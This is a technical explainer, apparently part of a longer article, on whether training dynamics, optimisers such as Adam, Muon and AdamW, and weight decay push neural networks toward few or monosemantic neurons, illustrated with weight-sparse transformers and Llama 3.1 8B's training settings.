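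A wide network with large initial weights can fit the data while its neurons' weight vectors hardly change direction, which is called the lazy regime. The network then behaves like a linear model whose output is the initial output plus the sum of each weight's small change multiplied by the output's initial gradient with respect to that weight. Training amounts to a kernel method with the tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their output gradients. In the feature-learning regime, the weight vectors turn a long way towards directions that suit the task.

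Chizat and Bach observed both regimes in a single training run. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons on two-dimensional data, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 40. The classifier first approached the largest-margin solution for the tangent kernel. With further training, it converged instead to the largest-margin solution for the variation norm, which favours few neurons. The kernel phase is visible only if the initial step size is inversely proportional to the scale of the initial weights.

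The network can leave the lazy regime because the logistic loss keeps the weights growing until their initial values no longer matter much. With the squared error, the gradient is zero once the network fits the data exactly, so without weight decay the network can stay at the kernel solution permanently.

A neuron that hardly turns during training keeps its random initial direction, which makes it polysemantic. It responds to a random mixture of whatever features the input contains, even if the network has plenty of neurons and classifies every example correctly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Frei and colleagues, larger initial weights left the neurons spread over more dimensions but hardly changed the accuracy, which fits this account. A network can therefore perform well without reaching the sparse solution that the theorems describe.

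### What Adam and Muon change

Most of the theorems describe gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If the gradients for two weights stay at 3 and 1, gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam moves equally far along both. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along the first one, Adam would move straight along the gradient. Its path therefore depends on the choice of axes, which is why Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam creates the extreme coordinates in the residual stream.

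Special axes don't guarantee few neurons. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) links gradient descent to the Euclidean length of the weights and Adam to the largest absolute weight. These measures differ when a neuron is duplicated. Splitting a ReLU neuron into two copies, with every weight divided by √2, leaves the function and the sum of squared weights unchanged, but lowers the largest weight by 29% if that weight belongs to the neuron. If training favours a large margin relative to the largest weight, it would therefore favour spreading a computation over copies instead of concentrating it in one neuron. By this calculation, Adam could single out the neuron axes and still use many neurons.

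Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix combines changes along several perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon sets all these strengths to about 1. If one direction has a strength of 3 and another of 0.1, gradient descent moves 30 times as far along the first, while Muon moves about equally far along both. Rotating the neurons rotates Muon's step in the same way, so unlike Adam, Muon doesn't single out any axes, although the nonlinearity still does.

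Muon may also weaken the preference for few directions. In the early alignment described above, strong directions outgrow weak ones, and the network learns them one after another. Muon equalises their strengths, so weak directions may develop at the same time as strong ones.

The optimiser can affect which features a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows this with images in which both a digit and a pixel can predict the label. When the two disagreed and the digit was correct, gradient descent did better than Muon and Adam if the pixel was faint, but its performance suffered more than theirs as the pixel became brighter. Throughout training, a simple classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer, so the network still represented the digit but gave the pixel more influence. This experiment concerns the strength of features, not how many share a neuron.

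Optimisers also differ in speed. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, small ReLU networks reached a training loss of about 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 steps with Adam or Muon, but needed a million with gradient descent. (In the Muon runs, gradient descent still trained everything except the matrix between the two hidden layers.) Because the preference for a large margin takes effect late in training, a faster optimiser could reach that stage much sooner. But it might then approach a different solution, so step counts alone don't show how close a network is to using few neurons.

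### Why decoupled weight decay is not an L2 penalty

An L2 penalty, the squared penalty in the theorems, adds λ times each weight to that weight's gradient. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as shrinking every weight by a fixed percentage at each step, but with Adam it isn't, because Adam rescales the gradient. AdamW, a widely used variant, therefore uses decoupled weight decay, which leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately.

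The difference matters for the charge on neurons. Take a balanced neuron whose input and output weights both have length r, so that its strength is r². Suppose that each extra unit of strength would lower the loss by c. The three methods then balance growth and decay as follows:

| Method | Growth | Decay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with an L2 penalty | rc | λr | c = λ |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | rc/g | λr/g | c = λ |
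| Adam with decoupled weight decay | rc/g | λr | c = λg |

Here g is the typical size of the neuron's gradient, by which Adam divides. With an L2 penalty, every neuron, however small, must lower the loss by λ per unit of strength to survive, and this fixed threshold removes weak neurons. With decoupled decay, the required reduction depends on g. A neuron with smaller weights has a smaller gradient, and if random variation between training examples dominates g, then g is proportional to r. A neuron with weights a tenth as large then needs to lower the loss by only a tenth as much per unit of strength to survive.

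Decoupled decay thus has no fixed penalty that drives weak neurons to zero, and spreading the work over several copies of a neuron lowers the penalty. The calculation treats all weights within a neuron alike and ignores AdamW's running averages, so it needs an experimental test. It also shows only that extra neurons add little penalty, not that training creates them. Still, it suggests that we can't assume the L1 argument applies to AdamW just because both methods involve "weight decay".

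### Training with most weights set to zero

Limiting the number of connections is a more forceful way to influence how features are assigned to neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in 1,000 non-zero. After each AdamW step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all weights to be non-zero at first, then gradually lowered the number. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero.

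A sparse neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. A sparse neuron is also less likely to mix inputs by accident. If one connection in 1,000 remains, chosen at random, a neuron has a one-in-a-million chance of reading two particular coordinates. Training doesn't choose connections at random, but the calculation shows how much limiting connections reduces the opportunities for mixing.

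To see whether the models became easier to understand, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance, so the circuit was also necessary for the task.

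In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

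Not all neurons became monosemantic. Some components of the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that the layers may still be too narrow. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improved its performance and its circuits.

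Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on general text instead of chosen tasks. They removed a weight, found the tokens on which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and this partial restoration leaves it 0.002 above its original value, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They counted a rule as good if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, it covered no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

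On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed this test. In two models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the one with sparse weights and 1.5% in the one without. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, only 0.4% passed. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no short description that worked.

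It is less certain that the small circuits show how the whole model works. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results and gave four lines of evidence that the search can produce circuits that give the right answers without matching the full model's computation. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that fixing the other activations at their averages is an imperfect test.

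Jermyn and colleagues had tried sparse connections earlier, but even moderate sparsity raised the loss so much that ordinary layers performed better for the same amount of computation. They had fixed a random pattern of connections in advance, whereas Gao and colleagues let training choose the connections. This produced more readable models, but they still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Many of their neurons die during training, which wastes part of that computation. Gao and colleagues had not got beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

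## Which of the theorems' conditions large models meet

Ordinary language models train without the limits on connections that Gao and colleagues imposed, so any preference for few neurons must come from the mechanisms in the theorems, which apply only under certain conditions. Llama 3.1 8B is a good test case because Meta published its main settings. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 blocks, 4,096 entries in each token's vector, 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward block and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Meta's model card for *Llama 3.1 8B*.

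### A loss that cannot reach zero

Chizat and Bach's largest-margin theorem assumes that the network can fit any labels on the training inputs. It describes what happens long after the network has classified every example correctly. Language models don't reach this stage, because the same text can have several continuations.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which could continue with "doctor" or "lawyer". If this phrase appears four times in the training text, three times before "doctor" and once before "lawyer", the loss is lowest when the model gives "doctor" a probability of 75% and "lawyer" 25%. This requires their raw scores to differ by log 3 ≈ 1.1. A larger difference would raise the loss, so training does not keep increasing the weights in this direction. At this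 minimum, the average loss on the four examples is still 0.56, the entropy of the two continuations.

Part of the margin theory still applies. The word "run" never follows this phrase, but its probability is above zero at any finite score, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between "run" and the observed continuations widens. Thrampoulidis proved that when gradient descent trains a linear model with a fixed vector for each context, the weights in one subspace settle at finite values that match the observed frequencies. In the perpendicular directions, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one with the largest margin between tokens that followed a context and tokens that never did. The proof assumes that the linear model can both match the frequencies and separate these tokens. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives conditions under which the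 loss approaches the entropy when the context vectors are free to change too, though again no finite scores reach it.

Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so each usually has only one continuation in the training data, which a big enough model could in principle memorise. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 1,900 training tokens per parameter. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, the model would have to store about 1,900 bits in each 16-bit parameter.

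A large model also trains on most of its text only about once. For Llama 3, Meta removed near-duplicate documents and lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 15 trillion, which suggests roughly one pass on average. When nearly every step uses new text, training lowers the expected loss on text in general. Few continuations are impossible in general text, so the score differences that minimize this loss are finite for most tokens.

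The largest-margin results therefore suit tasks whose answers are certain and whose training examples repeat, such as modular addition. Predicting text isn't such a task, so Morwani and colleagues' proof that each neuron uses a single frequency doesn't carry over to it.

### What survives through weight decay

The L1 penalty on neurons doesn't require a perfect fit. Shenouda and colleagues' theorems for several outputs allow any loss that meets a mild continuity condition, which the next-token loss does. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022) note in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* that the bias late in training on such losses essentially matches that of an L2 penalty. Weight decay can therefore produce the same preference under weaker conditions.

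But the theorems describe networks that minimise the loss plus an L2 penalty. In Meta's test runs for choosing the size of its largest model, the weight decay at each step was 0.1 times the learning rate. This matches decoupled weight decay, which may have no fixed threshold that removes weak neurons, as calculated above.

Training time is less of a problem, because weight decay would have time to act even with a falling learning rate. At the 8B model's peak learning rate of 0.0003, the same weight decay setting would halve a weight that receives no gradient in about 23,000 steps. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes nearly a million steps at 16 million tokens per step, the batch size Meta lists for its largest model. However, training ends when the planned tokens run out, and the model need not have reached a minimum of the penalised loss by then.

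### The width bounds for a real model

The representer theorem for one output guarantees that some optimal network has at most N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. In a transformer's feed-forward block, every token position is an example. The block also has many outputs, because each neuron writes to all 4,096 entries of the residual stream. The relevant theory is therefore the multi-output one, which favors sharing neurons between outputs.

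A network with D outputs makes ND predictions on N examples, so the argument for one output gives a bound of about ND neurons. Shenouda and colleagues improved this to min{N², ND}, because the outputs on N examples span at most N dimensions, however large D is. For deep ReLU networks with an L2 penalty, Jacot and colleagues proved that N(N + 1) neurons per hidden layer are enough to match any local minimum.

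| Setting | Bound on neurons per layer | With N = 15 trillion and D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output | N | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| One hidden layer, D outputs | min{N², ND} | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Deep ReLU network | N(N + 1) | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

The layer has 14,336 neurons. The lowest bound is about a billion times larger than that, and the multi-output bound is about four trillion times larger. The multi-output bound would be below the layer's width only if the training text had at most 119 tokens, which is less than 500 characters of English.

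So the bounds don't guarantee sparsity in Llama, but they aren't evidence against it either. An upper bound of 10¹⁶ holds whether a layer needs ten neurons or all 14,336. Jacot and colleagues found that the number needed can be far below the bound. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits, for which their bound is about a million neurons per layer. The loss stopped improving at a width of about ten. It also levelled off near ten when they generated the data with a network whose hidden layers had ten neurons each. They could not guarantee that training had come close to the best solution, and for the generated data they had to keep the best of three runs at each width.

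They also constructed a task with N inputs in which every optimal network needs at least N²/4 neurons. For N = 10, the inputs are perpendicular, have length 1 and form two groups of five, and there is one output for each input. An input should produce 5 on its own output, 1 on the five outputs of the other group and 0 on the rest. Ten neurons, one per input, can do this with a total weight-decay penalty of 10√30 ≈ 54.8. Using one neuron for every pair of inputs from different groups takes 25 neurons but lowers the penalty to 50. Weight decay therefore favours more neurons than the task requires, and each responds to two perpendicular inputs.

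Measurements of trained models are therefore more informative than the bounds. Llama-family models have few dead neurons, which is evidence against neuron sparsity. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement. This is an example of circuit sparsity, which the bounds neither predict nor rule out.

Chizat and Bach's theorem depends on width in another way, because it requires the initial neurons to cover every direction. If 14,336 neurons start in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one nearest to any given direction is typically still about 86 degrees away, so even a layer this wide can be far from the infinite-width limit.

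### Gated neurons balance only two of their three sets of weights

Shenouda and colleagues' balance theorem requires a homogeneous activation function, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c. ReLU is homogeneous, so the theorem covers the neurons in OPT. Llama uses gated neurons with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Each neuron has gate weights g, up-projection weights u and down-projection weights v, and it adds

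(u · h) SiLU(g · h) v

to the residual stream, where h is the token's vector.

Doubling u and halving v leaves this output unchanged. The squared penalty on the two is therefore lowest when ‖u‖ = ‖v‖, just as in a ReLU neuron. The gate can't take part in this exchange, because SiLU isn't homogeneous. SiLU(1) is about 0.73, but SiLU(2) is about 1.76 instead of 1.46. After the best rescaling, the penalty on a neuron is

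λ(‖u‖·‖v‖ + ½‖g‖²)

The first term is the L1 penalty on strength. The second penalizes the gate by the same amount however weak the neuron's output is.

Splitting a gated neuron into duplicates increases the penalty because each copy needs a complete gate. If u, v and g all have length 1, the neuron has a penalty of 1.5, leaving out λ. Two copies with half the strength each have a penalty of 0.5 for u and v together and 0.5 for g, for a total of 2. Splitting a ReLU neuron in the same way leaves the penalty unchanged. An ordinary L2 penalty should therefore favor few neurons more strongly in a gated layer than in a ReLU layer.

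Abedsoltan and colleagues' experiment with 25 clusters fits this calculation, since their two gated networks used the fewest neurons. But their GELU network, which has no gate, used only slightly more, so gating can't fully explain the low counts. The calculation also doesn't apply directly to decoupled weight decay.

The penalty depends on v only through its length, which stays the same if the residual stream is rotated. Weight decay on this layer may thus favour few neurons, but it does not push a neuron to write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

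### Bounds for one layer at a time

The theory extends to deep networks most easily one layer at a time. Shenouda and colleagues studied a chain of functions, one per layer, with a penalty on the sum of the layers' variation norms. They proved that some optimal solution is an ordinary deep network with finitely many neurons in each layer. Their proof uses the fact that when all other layers are fixed, a layer only has to map N given input vectors to N given output vectors, which is a two-layer problem.

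They also derived a bound from the number of dimensions that a layer's vectors span. Let r_Φ be the number of dimensions that the layer's activations span over the training data, and r_Ψ the number that its outputs span. If a network minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty, some equally good version of it has at most r_Φ · r_Ψ neurons in that layer. This holds for any layer with a homogeneous activation function, regardless of the rest of the network.

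Finding the smaller layer is a convex problem. To shrink the VGG-19 and AlexNet layers described earlier, the researchers kept the neurons' activations fixed and solved for new output weights that produce the same outputs with the smallest total length Σ‖vₖ‖. They then removed the neurons whose new output weights were all zero.

| Layer | Original width | r_Φ | r_Ψ | Bound | Width after compression |
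|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, last | 512 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| AlexNet, last | 4,096 | 56 | 10 | 560 | 555 |
| AlexNet, second to last | 4,096 | 69 | 56 | 3,864 | 2,369 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 9,216 | 225 | 69 | 15,525 | 8,208 |

The dimensions are approximate because the count ignores very small singular values. Compressing all three AlexNet layers together changed test accuracy only from 72.17% to 72.13%. The layers whose outputs spanned few dimensions shrank most, and a classifier with ten classes limits the last layer's outputs to ten dimensions.

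The outputs of a block in Llama are combinations of its activations, so r_Φ is at least r_Ψ, and the bound is at least r_Ψ². For the bound to fall below 14,336, the block's outputs over the whole training text would have to span at most 119 of the 4,096 dimensions it writes to. That seems unlikely for a model that predicts so many different tokens, though Shenouda and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

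They also proved that, for some outputs, the convex problem has no solution with fewer than r_Φ neurons. A layer whose activations span nearly 14,336 dimensions might therefore need almost all of its neurons. Measuring r_Φ in a language model would reveal more about its sparsity than counting its training tokens.

The bound also holds for gated layers, by the calculation above. Removing a surplus gated neuron also removes its gate charge, so no optimal gated layer can have more than r_Φ · r_Ψ neurons. For ReLU layers, the theorem guarantees only that some optimal layer stays within the bound.

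### Why there is no variation norm for deep networks

These results apply to one layer at a time and leave open which functions a deep network as a whole is biased toward. The natural measure of this bias is a function's representation cost, which is the smallest sum of squared weights that lets an L-layer network compute the function, divided by L. Parhi and Ongie explain that this cost exists by definition, but that nobody has found a description of it for ReLU networks with more than two layers.

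Depth changes how the weight penalty grows with the size of the function. Multiplying every layer's weights by c^(1/L) in an L-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by c and its penalty by c^(2/L). With two layers the penalty grows by a factor of c, as it must for a norm. With four layers it grows by √c, so a function 16 times as large has only four times the penalty. Parhi and Ongie list as an open question whether the functions with finite penalty even form a linear space.

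Depth also changes which functions a network can compute with few neurons. The pyramid-shaped function max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has an infinite variation norm, so no finite network with one hidden layer can compute it exactly, but a small three-layer network can.

Deep linear networks are the best-understood case. Their representation cost is the sum of the singular values of the overall matrix, each raised to the power 2/L, where L is the number of layers. With two layers, a matrix with singular values 4 and 4 has the same representation cost as one with 8 and 0, which is 8. With four layers, the first matrix has a representation cost of 4 and the second about 2.8. As the depth goes to infinity, the representation cost approaches the matrix's rank, which is the number of dimensions it uses.

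For very deep ReLU networks, Parhi and Ongie report that the cost lies between two nonlinear versions of rank. The upper one is the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions the function can pass through between input and output. The cost may equal the bottleneck rank, but this is still a conjecture. Either way, rank doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so a preference for low rank doesn't favour the neuron axes.

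A deep network can still end up with few neuron directions. In one small experiment by Jacot and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons learned from 42 images to tell three digits apart. In both layers, the neurons gathered along three rays, so three neurons per layer would have been enough.

### What carries over to attention

None of these theorems describes the representation cost of a network with attention. The single-layer results still apply to a ReLU block in a transformer, because they treat everything outside that layer as fixed.

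A lemma about linear networks partly covers attention. Parhi and Ongie state that an L2 penalty on two matrices that act only through their product amounts to a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. The value and output matrices in an attention head are such a pair, because only a weighted average over tokens comes between them. An L2 penalty therefore favours heads that move information through few dimensions, but again it does not single out any axes.

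### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Does Llama 3.1 8B meet it? | Consequence for the sparsity prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The network can fit the training data perfectly | No, the next token is uncertain and the model is too small to memorise the text | Largest-margin results don't apply, but results for weight decay don't need this condition |
| Training continues long after a perfect fit | No, the model sees most text about once | The late preference for a small variation norm never takes over |
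| Training minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty | Probably not, because the decay appears to be decoupled and training stops after a set number of tokens | The L1 charge may be weaker or have no fixed threshold |
| The layer is wider than the bound on neurons | No, 14,336 neurons against a bound of 6 × 10¹⁶ | The theorem promises no sparsity and rules none out |
| The initial neurons cover every direction | No, the nearest neuron is typically about 86 degrees away | Infinite-width results need not hold |
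| The activation function is homogeneous | Partly, since the up and down projections balance but the gate does not | An L2 penalty would still charge for strength, and the gate charge would discourage duplicates |
| The layer has one output | No, it has 4,096 | Outputs share neurons, and the optimum can use more neurons than necessary |
| The network has one hidden layer | No, it has 32 blocks with attention between them | Bounds hold only for single layers, and depth may favour few dimensions instead of few neurons |
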